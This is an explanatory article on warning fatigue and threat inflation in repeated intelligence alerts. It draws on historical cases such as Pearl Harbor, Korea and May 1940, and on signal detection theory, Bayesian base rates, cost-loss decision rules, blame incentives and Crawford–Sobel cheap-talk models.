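# Warning Fatigue and Threat Inflation in Repeated Intelligence Alerts

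## What warning fatigue and threat inflation are

Warning fatigue occurs when a person responds less to warnings as they accumulate. Suppose an intelligence service has told a prime minister nine times in one winter that a neighbouring army is about to attack, and no attack has come. The service now issues a tenth warning, and she has to decide whether to call up the reserves again.

Threat inflation is the warner's error of presenting a threat as more likely, closer or more serious than the evidence supports. It can result from warning fatigue and also make it worse. An intelligence officer who notices that the prime minister has stopped listening may be tempted to word the next warning more strongly. If nothing happens again, the prime minister has one more reason to ignore the warning after that. Much of the early writing on the subject came from people who studied surprise attacks, but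 anyone who must decide how often to alert a busy person faces the same problem, including the designers of AI agents that stop to ask their users for permission.

### How a warning reaches a decision

Several people must act before a defender can respond to an enemy's preparations. Someone collects information, an analyst judges what it means, the analyst's agency puts the judgement in writing, a leader reads and believes it, and someone moves the troops or closes the airport. In a training handbook from the early 1970s, Cynthia Grabo, a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, described how a warning can lose force along the way. The Joint Military Intelligence College later published a shortened version as *Anticipating Surprise* (2002).

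Information is first lost because there is too much of it. Grabo writes that in a crisis the flow of reports to an analyst can grow tenfold, and that tired people put aside items whose importance they would see on a quieter day. Before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, American agencies held a great deal of reliable information, but several pieces that bore directly on Soviet intentions apparently never reached senior officials. The analyst's judgement is another weak point, because nobody can prove in advance what a foreign government will decide. Grabo remarked in a later pamphlet, *Warning Intelligence* (1987), that more rigorous academic training may make it harder for an analyst to reach a conclusion on evidence that the next day's reports could overturn.

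American agencies negotiate the wording of their texts, a process they call "coordination", and caveats can pile up until the analyst's meaning is lost. A leader who has time for only the first paragraph will miss an ominous phrase on page six. Grabo also distrusted the statement that the enemy can attack if he decides to, because readers may infer that the enemy has not decided yet.

Whether a leader believes a warning depends on the evidence and on her confidence in the people who wrote it, but even if she believes it, she may not act. On 15 November 1950 an interagency committee in Washington reached a judgement that, in Grabo's reading, gave substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention in the Korean War. No one ordered the American and allied forces to halt their advance towards the Chinese border, and the Chinese offensive struck them on 26 November. In a passage reproduced in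 SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling attributed part of the difficulty to people's inability to "rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late.

Warning fatigue does most of its damage at the end of this path, when the leader decides whether to believe a warning and whether to act on it. It can also set in earlier. Analysts can tire of the reports they receive from others, and a warner who expects disbelief may keep quiet.

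### The basic terms

Strategic warning is warning that an attack is likely, without details of its time, place or method. Tactical warning gives details of when, where or how. Jack Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, defines the terms in much the same way. Grabo distinguishes them by the time remaining, and reserves "tactical" for when forces are already moving or can't be recalled. A defender can have strategic warning without tactical warning. In 1945 the Japanese watched Soviet forces gather in the Far East for about seven months and concluded, correctly, that the Soviet Union would attack their army in Manchuria and would be ready at any time after 1 August. The attack came around midnight on 8 August, and according to Grabo's *Strategic Warning*, an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, the army in Manchuria had no immediate notice of it.

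The distinction matters for fatigue because only a warning that gives a date can fail on a particular day. A strategic warning, which gives no date, offers a leader less to act on, and a leader who has heard it every week for a year may well begin to doubt it.

A false alarm is a warning not followed by the event it warned of, and a miss is an event that came without a warning. How many of each a service produces depends partly on its warning threshold, the strength of evidence at which it issues a warning. The paper *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes an analyst who has seen some signals in a fast-changing situation and can alert the decision-maker now or wait until she knows more. A service that warns on weaker evidence will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. It needs better evidence or better analysts to reduce both.

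A false alarm does not always mean that someone made a mistake. The enemy may have planned to attack and changed his mind, or the defender's precautions may have deterred him. The warning may also have given the right odds. Grabo thought that if the US had judged in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 per cent chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, it would probably have dispersed its fleet, and few people would now call such a warning excessive. But a service that warns whenever it sees a one-in-ten chance of attack, and estimates those chances well, should expect about nine in ten of its warnings to be followed by no attack. The prime minister's record that winter is consistent with excellent intelligence, and such records are common because attacks are rare.

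Threat inflation is a different charge because it means claiming more than the evidence supported at the time, so an inflated warning can still come true by luck. The same one-in-ten judgement becomes inflated when the service writes "probable". A service also inflates a threat when it reports an "imminent" attack but knows only that troops are assembling, or when it describes preparations for a border raid as preparations for an invasion.

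Grabo rejected the idea that warning officers exist to present the worst case. She wrote that a service that constantly did so would lose all credibility and be guilty of "crying wolf". She wanted analysts to include improbable disasters but report them as improbable. But even people who have spent a long time discussing the same evidence attach quite different likelihoods to words such as "probably" and "likely", so a careful writer can inflate a threat in the reader's mind without intending to.

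### Four causes of fatigue

People use "fatigue" for at least four different conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar form of warning fatigue is the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alarms lower belief in the next warning. For at least a year before June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that North Korea would attack the South on a specific date. When another report named a date in June, analysts believed it no more than the earlier ones, but this time the attack came. Grabo places little blame on the analysts because the sources were uncertain and she suspected that the North Korean or Soviet services had planted most or all of the reports. It is reasonable to discount a source that has often been wrong, and experimenters have since tried to measure how much people do so. It is largely up to the warner to fix the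 problem, by passing on fewer bad reports or explaining why the latest one deserves more trust.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, and it can occur without false alarms. Suppose a garrison is shelled every night and a siren sounds before each bombardment. After a month, the soldiers still fully believe the siren, but some finish their card game before walking to the shelter. Greater accuracy cannot help, because the siren is already perfectly accurate. Changing the signal might help, as might adding a second signal for the heaviest bombardments.

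Sometimes the recipient has too many items for the time available. An official with twenty minutes and forty warnings will overlook some of them even if she trusts every one. Davis mentions a senior policymaker who was indignant about periodic warning lists because he thought the bureaucracy was issuing warnings to meet weekly deadlines and quotas. Somebody has to rank the items and leave most of them out, accepting that an omitted one may turn out to matter.

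Finally, precautions are a burden each time they are taken. A government that has called up its reservists three times since the spring may believe the fourth warning as firmly as the first, but hesitate to act because the harvest is due, the money has been spent, and the last call-up alarmed the public. Grabo adds that mobilisation can provoke the attack it is meant to guard against. A more convincing warning would change little in such a case, but less burdensome precautions would help, as would permanent ones. Davis gives the example of a householder who cannot know when a burglar will come and so buys good locks and outdoor lights. He also notes that some observers see the inaction before 11 September 2001 as a case of "inconvenient warning", in which the burden of precautions discouraged action.

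Davis names three of these causes when explaining why officials reject or delay action: other demands on their attention, their memory of false warnings, and the burden of measures that may prove "unnecessary". He does not mention habituation. In principle, one could often tell the causes apart by questioning the recipient. An official who no longer believes the warnings will rate an attack as unlikely, and an overloaded one will not have read the warning. A habituated official will describe the danger correctly but still respond slowly, while one concerned about the burden of acting will describe it correctly and explain why she cannot act.

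Historical records seldom allow that kind of test. In the first week of October 1969, the US interagency warning committee began forecasting a major North Vietnamese offensive on the Plain of Jars in Laos in its Watch Report. The forecast ran for eight consecutive weeks before the committee dropped it. According to Grabo, the committee did so because readers had begun to question an offensive that had not arrived and the warning was losing its impact, not because it thought the forecast was wrong. The committee renewed the forecast in mid-January, and the offensive came in mid-February. The readers' doubt looks like the cry-wolf effect and the fading impact could be habituation, but her account does not give enough detail to separate the two.

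### How the idea entered the study of intelligence

Historians of intelligence first studied the problem through Pearl Harbor. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, who worked at the RAND Corporation, distinguished between signals, the evidence that pointed to the coming attack, and noise, the mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere, such as towards a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Several agencies held relevant evidence, but bureaucracy delayed some of it, security rules kept other parts from circulating, and no central decision-maker put it together. Wohlstetter describes a failure to recognise danger, whereas the villagers in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf hear a clear warning and don't believe it. The two failures are related because every false alarm adds to the noise around the next true one.

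By 1969, Barton Whaley was using the fable of the boy who cried wolf as an explanation in a study of deception and surprise in war. He found that surprise was more likely when there had been more false alerts. Grabo quoted him at length and added, from an analyst's perspective, that true warnings often look false because attacks run late. Of 162 attacks with a set date, about 44 per cent started late, 5 per cent started early and 51 per cent kept to schedule. Weather and administrative problems caused most of the delays. The large movements of troops and supplies that an observer can see may also finish weeks before the attack, leaving little to detect except staff conferences and final orders. Good collection therefore produces early warnings, which leave more time before the attack for people to conclude that the warnings were wrong.

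Grabo's chief example is the German attack in the west in May 1940. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin of nearly every date that Hitler set, beginning with 12 November 1939, and of the postponements. Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice of the final date, 10 May, but by Grabo's account the Dutch did not alert their forces. They discounted this exceptionally well-placed source because his accurate reports described plans that Hitler then changed.

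The example is strong, but it does not show that repeated alarms must lead to disbelief. Belgium had also received numerous warnings, and it put its forces on general alert. Whaley's correlation could also have another explanation. An attacker who keeps moving the date causes false alarms and is harder to predict, so false alarms and surprise would occur together even if nobody had come to trust the warnings less.

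Grabo advised analysts to concentrate on whether the enemy is preparing to attack, which they have a good chance of judging correctly, and to be very wary of predicting when, so that they avoid a string of failed dates. Yet she also told them to repeat a warning for as long as the danger lasted. In *Anticipating Surprise* she recounts an old supervisor's story about an official who is reminded after a disaster that he was warned, and who replies that "you did not say it often enough, or loud enough". Her advice to repeat warnings is in tension with her account of crying wolf, and she never says how many repetitions are too many.

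## Why most warnings of rare attacks turn out false

Grabo advised analysts to avoid strings of failed predictions, but skill alone cannot prevent them. When attacks are rare, even a very accurate service will usually raise many more false alarms than true ones. Signal detection theory, a method of measuring how well an observer tells real events from background noise, explains why. It grew out of military efforts to spot aircraft by radar. McClelland (2011) recommended it to American intelligence agencies as a way to measure their performance in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*.

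### Overlapping evidence

The theory sorts days into those on which an attack is coming and those on which none is. The service either warns or stays silent, so a day can end in a hit (an attack it warned of), a miss, a false alarm or a correct silence. But the evidence varies in strength, and much the same evidence appears on both kinds of day. An army moves troops and calls up reservists both when it is rehearsing an invasion and when it is about to invade. Egypt exploited this before its attack on Israel in 1973 by holding the same exercise every year.

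Even professionals disagree about which signs would prove that an attack is coming. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a meeting at which American military planners spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and ended up disagreeing more than when they started. Copple counts the field hospitals that Russia set up near the Ukrainian border in February 2022 as tactical warning of the invasion. But a service that waits for signs that strong may get them only days before the attack, or never.

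Because the evidence before attacks overlaps with the evidence on quiet days, lowering the warning threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Signal detection theorists plot this tradeoff as a curve, with the hit rate (the share of attacks that the service warned of) on one axis and the false alarm rate (the share of quiet days on which it warned) on the other. Each threshold is a point on the curve, so changing the threshold only moves the service along it. A service that guessed would have equal hit and false alarm rates, which would put it on the diagonal line. Better evidence or better analysts move the whole curve further from that line.

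McClelland illustrates the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms with two incidents in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987, the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet but did not judge it hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the Stark attack probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk false alarms. Two incidents cannot prove that, but they show that both kinds of error can be deadly.

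### The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio

Two measures of false alarms have nearly the same name and can give wildly different figures. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* gives his results for 2,803 forecasts:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
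| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 72 were wrong, so his false alarm ratio was 72%. His false alarm rate was only 2.6%, because he forecast a tornado on just 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one. Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either figure. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast "no tornado".

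Specialists also confuse the two measures. *False alarms and close calls*, by Barnes and colleagues, reported a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that no tornado followed about three in four warnings. That figure is a false alarm ratio, and they later published a correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009). They also surveyed 26 articles in American meteorological journals that used the terms and found that 10 did not use them consistently with the accepted definitions.

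The ratio of false warnings to true ones matters more for warning fatigue than the false alarm rate does. A leader remembers the warnings she received, but she has no reason to remember the hundreds of quiet days when the service rightly issued no warning, which keep its false alarm rate low.

### What the base rate does

Suppose an attack comes on 0.2% of days, or one day in 500, and a warning system catches 90% of attacks but raises an alarm on 5% of quiet days. Over 10,000 days, about 27 years, there will be 20 attacks, and the system will catch 18 of them. The other 9,980 days will be quiet, and the system will raise false alarms on 5% of them, or 499 days. So 18 of its 517 alarms will be true, about 3.5%, with about 28 false alarms for each true one.

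Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer directly:

Probability of attack given an alarm = (0.9 × 0.002) ÷ (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) ≈ 0.035

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of an attack about seventeenfold, from 0.2% to 3.5%. When there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.02%.

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. A system that caught all 20 would still be right in only 3.9% of its alarms, because the false alarms come from the much larger number of quiet days. To be right half the time while still catching 90% of attacks, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.18%. McClelland gives the example of a drug test with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, used in a company where 2% of employees use drugs. Only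 28% of those who test positive are users, even though the base rate is ten times higher than in the attack example. McClelland notes that doctors diagnosing appendicitis are far less accurate than this test.

The following table shows whether the service could solve the problem by raising its threshold alone, with the same evidence and analysts. The figures are based on the assumption that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve on both kinds of day, with the same spread but a higher average before attacks.

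| Threshold | Attacks caught | Quiet days with an alarm | True alarms in 10,000 days | False alarms in 10,000 days | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| Medium | 73% | 1% | 15 | 100 | 13% |
| High | 43% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

At the high threshold the service misses more than half of all attacks, and its warnings are still wrong slightly more often than right.

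These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the base rate of surprise attack so precisely. The rate also changes over time, since attacks tend to come during crises. If the chance of an attack on a given day rose to 10% in a severe crisis, two-thirds of the low-threshold system's alarms would be correct. A leader who dismissed those alarms because of the system's record in calmer years would make a serious mistake.

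### When to act on a warning that is probably false

A leader may be wise to act on a warning even if it has only a 3.5% chance of being right. Meteorologists use the cost-loss rule for such decisions. If protection costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the event has probability p, then the average loss from doing nothing is p × L. Protection is worth buying when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C ÷ L.

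*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's villagers. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour, and a wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. They should therefore respond whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10% and accept up to nine false alarms in ten, but in the fable they give up after two or three.

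Suppose a day's alert costs a defender £2 million and would avert £100 million of damage from an attack. Under the rule, the leader should act when the probability of attack is above 2%, so she should act on the 3.5% warning. Over the 10,000 days, she pays £1,034 million for 517 alerts and loses £200 million in the two attacks that the system misses, a total of £1,234 million. If she had ignored every warning, the 20 attacks would have cost her £2,000 million. The 499 false alarms were part of a sensible policy, and she would have been wrong to treat each one as a blunder by the service.

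The calculation depends on how much damage the alert prevents. If it averts only half, L falls to £50 million, the probability must exceed 4%, and the same warning no longer justifies an alert. An analyst who waits for better evidence may leave too little time for a full response, so the model in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* includes the lead time that a response needs.

Acting on the low threshold's alarms is better than ignoring them, but the medium threshold is better still. With the original costs, the total for the medium threshold in the table is about £777 million, compared with £1,234 million for the low threshold and £1,167 million for the high one. The low threshold does badly because 3.5% is an average over strong and weak alarms. For the weakest, the chance of an attack is only about one in 300, far below the 2% that would justify an alert. But even at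 the medium threshold, about 87% of the warnings are false.

Forecasters in other fields accept this. The meteorologists' online guide *Forecast verification* says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss would have very serious consequences. The same reasoning applies to Grabo's Pearl Harbor example if dispersing the fleet would have done little harm compared with losing it.

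### When recipients stop responding

The cost-loss rule assumes that people act whenever acting is worthwhile. If they respond less as false alarms mount, as some experiments have found, the best threshold changes. Suppose a service can catch 70% of attacks with a high threshold or 90% with a low one. With the high threshold, the leader trusts the service enough to act on 90% of its warnings, which protects her against 63% of attacks (0.7 × 0.9). With the low threshold, she hears so many false alarms that she acts on only half of the warnings, so she is protected against only 45% of attacks (0.9 × 0.5), even though the service catches more of them.

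Roulston and Smith built this effect into the cost-loss rule. In their simplest model, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and compliance equals the warning threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 30% gets action on 30% of her warnings. If protection costs almost nothing, she should warn a user who always complies of even the slightest risk. If compliance instead falls with the threshold, the share of losses that the user avoids is t × (1 − t²), where t is both the threshold and the compliance rate, and 1 − t² is the share of losses that come after a warning. The product is greatest when t is about 58%, and even then the user avoids only about 38% of the losses. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for early warnings of severe weather. That threshold would look far too high under the ordinary cost-loss rule.

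They then let the user's tolerance for false alarms vary. In the most favourable case, protection costs 1% of the loss, confident forecasts are common, and false alarms only mildly put the user off. The best threshold in that case is about 30% instead of 1%. This change raises compliance from roughly 40% to 79% and cuts the user's expected costs by more than half.

Attack warning probably falls under much less favourable conditions in the model, where confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms. Raising the threshold then reduces expected costs by less than 5%, because these users respond only to near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can hardly ever give. A service in this position will gain little from warning less often, and needs either better evidence or a leader who understands why most of its warnings will be false.

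Roulston and Smith assumed their compliance curve rather than measuring it. They call the real relationship poorly understood, and suggest that people may respond to the most recent false alarms or copy their neighbours. A higher threshold also withholds information. A leader who would act on a 1% chance of attack will hear nothing about a 25% chance if the service warns only at 30% or higher. Roulston and Smith therefore prefer that forecasters publish probabilities and leave the decision to the user.

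Some experimental evidence supports that advice. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students play 100 rounds of a cost-loss game and found that flat recommendations were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than stated probabilities. But the chance of a loss in their game averaged 50%, so the result may not carry over to warnings that are right one time in thirty.

### Alarms that may have prevented the attack

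False alarms are harder to count for attacks than for tornadoes, because a warning can lead an army to call off its attack and then be recorded as a false alarm. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, writing for the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence (KCSI), point out that such a success can look like crying wolf. They think it can make the intelligence service more cautious and the leader less responsive next time, just as a real false alarm can.

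A warning that leads to precautions which deter the attack is counted as a false alarm, and this can make a service's record look much worse. Suppose a service issues 100 warnings, 20 of them about attacks that the enemy intends to carry out, and fails to warn of another five. If nobody reacted to the warnings, its false alarm ratio and hit rate would both be 80%. If the leader's precautions persuade the enemy to cancel half of the 20 attacks, the service will have 10 hits, 90 false alarms and five misses, so the false alarm ratio rises to 90% and the hit rate falls to 67%. If the precautions deterred all 20, every warning would count as a false alarm and the hit rate would be zero.

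Other errors make a service look better than it is. Precautions can provoke an attack that the enemy had not decided on, and the warning then counts as a hit. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) lists both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions among the obstacles to learning from experience in intelligence. Vague wording also helps the warner, because nobody can score a statement that an attack "could" happen when it is compatible with any outcome. McClelland searched unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the formal joint assessments of the American agencies, and found frequent use of such words.

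The number of false alarms also depends on how the scorer interprets each warning. Nearly all of Oster's reports to the Dutch were false alarms if judged by the dates they gave, but they were correct from the beginning that Germany was preparing to attack in the west.

Case histories add another bias. Chan argues in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* that retrospective studies of warning failures are biased in important ways, and that accuracy alone is a poor test of a warning if one ignores the policy it served. Historians have more reason to study Pearl Harbor than a week in which an analyst raised an alarm and nothing followed. The National Research Council makes a similar point about investment advisers, who get too much credit for predicting a crash when nobody counts their false predictions. Omitting forgotten alarms makes the measured false alarm ratio too low, while counting deterred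 attacks as false alarms makes it too high, and there is no general way to know which error is larger.

This uncertainty also gives a poor warner an excuse. After any quiet week, she can claim that her alarm deterred the enemy, and nobody can refute her without knowing what the enemy had planned. Captured orders or defectors' testimony sometimes settle the question, but usually long after the leader has had to decide how to respond to the next warning.

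## Why warners overstate threats

Two services can have the same record of false alarms even if only one exaggerated. Suppose each issues 100 warnings over a decade, always on evidence that gives a 10 per cent chance of attack, and attacks follow ten of each service's warnings. The first service put the chance at 10 per cent each time, so it has a low warning threshold, which the cost-loss rule may justify. The second put it at 70 per cent each time, which amounts to predicting 70 attacks, so it inflated the threat.

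Inflation can also add false alarms. Suppose a service has promised the prime minister that it will warn her only when an attack is more likely than not. An analyst whose evidence supports a 30% chance writes 55%, so the service issues a warning, and about seven in ten warnings like it will be false alarms. In effect, the analyst has lowered the service's threshold, but the prime minister doesn't know that and can't allow for it.

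A service can reduce false alarms by raising its threshold for warning, but it will then miss more attacks. It can also reduce them by correcting inflated claims, and it loses nothing by doing so, provided that it still tells the leader about the weaker evidence and describes it accurately.

Writers disagree about whether threat inflation has to be deliberate. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves the term for people who knowingly exaggerate to persuade. She uses "threat emphasis" for people who sincerely believe a danger is massive and appeal to fear to get others to act, but concedes that an observer can rarely tell the two apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. Under a broader definition, an analyst who honestly reads too much into weak evidence also inflates the threat, and misleads the leader just as badly.

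### How blame and competition encourage warnings

*New Global Disclosure Release Analyzes Intelligence Failures* (Stech, 2000), which excerpts Stech's 1979 review for the US Office of Naval Research, describes agencies that dread failing to warn and leaders who dread false alarms. Suppose an analyst expects 50 times as much blame for a missed attack as for a false alarm. She protects herself by warning whenever the chance of attack exceeds about 2%. If the leader thinks an alert is worthwhile only above 10%, the analyst has reason to send warnings that the leader has reason to ignore whenever the chance is between those two levels. According to Stech, leaders end up treating many warnings as an agency's attempt to avoid blame.

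Analysts have reason to fear being blamed for a missed attack. After an attack, people exaggerate how foreseeable it was and judge decisions by how things turned out. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, list both habits among the reasons why arguments over blame start so easily and are so hard to end. Grønning and Stenslie's KCSI article names three chiefs who lost their posts after warning failures. They headed Israel's military intelligence during the Hamas attack of October 2023, France's military intelligence when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the US Secret Service when a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024.

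Fear of blame also leads analysts to write some warnings mainly to leave a record. An analyst who has written that an attack "cannot be ruled out" can cite that sentence if an attack leads to an inquiry. The sentence is nearly always true, so it does not overstate the threat, but a mild remark late in a report is a weak defence. She therefore has a reason to move it to the first paragraph and word it more strongly.

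Agencies also compete for a leader's time. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the National Intelligence University, treats warning as communication meant to achieve an effect, and an agency that needs an effect will be tempted to choose words that produce it. The President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence summary that the US president receives each day, shows how this can happen without false statements. In a passage published by the White House (2005), a commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman judged the daily reports on Iraqi weapons before the war "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the agencies' formal joint estimate. The daily reports' headlines and constant repetition suggested many corroborating reports when there were very few. The commission's criticism does not depend on the White House's own reasons for publicising a passage that blamed the agencies.

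A leader's curiosity can have a similar effect. When she asks about an item in the morning's summary, the agencies may answer with another item. Her colleagues then see more and more reports on the subject, even though the agencies have learned little about it.

Budgets and jobs can also depend on a threat. Rosenberg observes that a body set up to deal with one danger, such as the US National Counterterrorism Center, has an incentive to keep people convinced that the danger is serious. According to a chapter from the Cato Institute, few people push back because the benefits of an expansive foreign policy go to a small number of groups, which organise to promote it, while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else.

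### What makes warners and leaders hold back

A service that has raised several false alarms may instead keep quiet about the next danger out of embarrassment. Grabo adds that an analyst who has put a view in print is extremely reluctant to change it. If he has told the prime minister since the spring that no attack is coming, he cannot warn her in the autumn without admitting a mistake. Stech notes that people tend not to pass bad news up a hierarchy, especially when it reflects badly on them.

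An adviser who has been wrong may also lose the credibility to press a point. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) reports that Israeli commanders thought an attack more probable in May 1973, when none came, than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Betts's account is second-hand, taken from another scholar, Michael Handel.

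People who deny every warning can build an enviable record, as Finley would have done by always forecasting "no tornado". Betts repeats a story about a man in the Foreign Office's research department in London who reputedly said he had been wrong only twice after rejecting every prediction of war that worried colleagues brought him, year after year, from 1903 to 1950.

Leaders have reasons to be cautious about acting on warnings. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer argues in The Cipher Brief that a leader who acts on a warning that comes to nothing visibly loses political capital, damages relationships or gains a reputation for crying wolf. If she ignores a warning that proves right, she shares the blame with colleagues, predecessors and institutions. That seems to conflict with Rosenberg's view that underestimating a threat usually hurts politicians more than overestimating it.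 They can both be right if talking about a threat and acting on it carry different political risks. A minister can call a threat grave at little risk to herself, but closing the airports over a false alarm will anger travellers. Neither writer measures these risks, and Rosenberg gives an exception to her rule. In 2012 Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States, and Romney suffered for it, largely because he seemed to be underrating terrorism.

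Tetlock and Mellers think the opposing pressures can produce a cycle. Critics attack an agency for missing something, so it lowers its threshold for warning. False alarms then give it a reputation for crying wolf, and it raises the threshold until it misses something else. They point out that critics blamed American agencies for failing to connect the evidence before 11 September 2001 and then for connecting too much of it over Iraq. The pattern also fits McClelland's interpretation of the *Stark* and *Vincennes* incidents. But Tetlock and Mellers do not measure the cycle, and two successive failures on different subjects could have had separate causes.

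An agency may spend years moving back and forth along the same signal detection curve, trading missed attacks for false alarms and back again, without getting better at telling attacks from exercises. One proposed remedy is to score forecasts openly and to judge how likely an event is separately from which error would be worse. Repeated blame makes agencies less willing to accept this, because a vague forecast gives critics less to attack.

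### Why more warning does not cure surprise

After a surprise attack, reformers often want intelligence services to warn more readily. Betts argued that this could not prevent the major failures, which happened mainly because leaders dismissed correct estimates. A more sensitive warning system would also produce more false alarms, which would give leaders more reason to dismiss the next estimate.

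He was equally sceptical of worst-case analysis, in which planners act on the most dangerous reading of the evidence. He placed it among the remedies that are either impractical or create new problems while solving old ones. A country that followed the rule strictly would mobilise whenever its neighbour held an exercise. After a few expensive mobilisations, its government would start judging which exercises looked harmless, and would again depend on the judgement that the rule was meant to replace. Stech adds that analysts who assume both hostility and the worst case overestimate what an enemy can do.

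Another common proposal is to create more agencies, so that one agency's mistake does not prevent a warning. After the 1973 war, reformers in Israel wanted a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry and more independent civilian intelligence. Betts matched their proposals with existing American institutions, but American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war. Chan concluded that competing agencies were unlikely to solve the problems behind past surprises and might make them worse.

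Arithmetic supports part of Chan's concern. Suppose five agencies each raise a false alarm on 5% of quiet days and catch 90% of attacks, and their errors are independent. The leader will hear at least one false warning on about 23% of quiet days. If she instead waits until three of the five agree, she will face a false alarm on only about 0.1% of quiet days and still catch 99% of attacks. Competing agencies would be very useful if their errors were independent, but real agencies read many of the same reports and share many of the same assumptions, so they tend to be wrong together.

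Grabo favoured hearing dissenters. She thought that someone had probably been right in every warning failure, and that the minority was right more often than not. But her sample consists of failures, and when an agency fails to foresee an attack, only the people who disagreed with it can have been right. Her sample leaves out the dissenters who predicted attacks that never came. Leaders should ask for minority views, but they cannot assume that the minority is usually right.

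### When every report says "imminent"

Readers adjust to writers who exaggerate. Suppose a leader receives 100 reports in a year that each call an attack "imminent", and attacks follow six of them. She learns to read "imminent" as a 6% chance. If she orders an alert only when the chance is above 10%, she will ignore every "imminent" report, including any that rest on excellent evidence.

A new officer then joins one of the agencies and reports honestly. He thinks a particular attack has a 30% chance of happening and calls it "a serious possibility, but not imminent". The leader has not seen such mild wording all year. She assumes that anyone with decent evidence would have written "imminent", so she takes the report to mean a 1% chance. Had he written "imminent", she would have read it as 6%, which is still too low but closer to his estimate. He therefore has to exaggerate to give her a more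 accurate belief. If he does, he adds to the exaggerated reports she receives and has no stronger word left for when he sees evidence of a 90% chance.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of problem in 1982. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and their interests differ somewhat. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. In a simple version, an officer warns a leader about a danger that is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. The leader wants her readiness to match the danger, but the officer always wants it to be 10 points higher than the danger.

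The officer cannot credibly report exact numbers in this arrangement. If the leader believed every number, he would report 60 when he saw a danger of 50, and once she learned to subtract 10, he would report 70. But he can still convey a rough category, such as "low" for any danger below 30 and "high" for anything above it. The leader then sets readiness at the midpoint of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". An officer who sees a danger of exactly 30 wants a readiness of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so he has no preference between the words. He prefers the response to "low" when the danger is below 30 and the response to "high" when it is above 30, so he has no reason to lie.

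With a 10-point disagreement, the officer can convey at most two categories. If he wanted only 5 extra points of readiness, he could convey three, and if he wanted 25 or more, the leader would learn nothing from his messages. The "high" category covers 70 points of the scale, so she loses detail at the dangerous end, where she probably needs it most. The officer gains nothing in return, because she allows for his bias and her readiness still averages 50, the same as the average danger.

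The model gives an upper limit on what the officer can convey. It also allows an outcome in which the leader ignores every message and the officer has no reason to choose his words carefully. Real officers have some advantages over the one in the model, such as being able to show the leader photographs and knowing they will have to brief her again.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a sender who gives a receiver repeated messages. The receiver does not know whether the sender shares her interests or opposes them, but after each message she learns whether it was true. Accurate messages build the sender's credibility. A hostile sender may therefore tell the truth for a while and then lie when enough is at stake. Once the receiver discovers the lie, she stops believing him.

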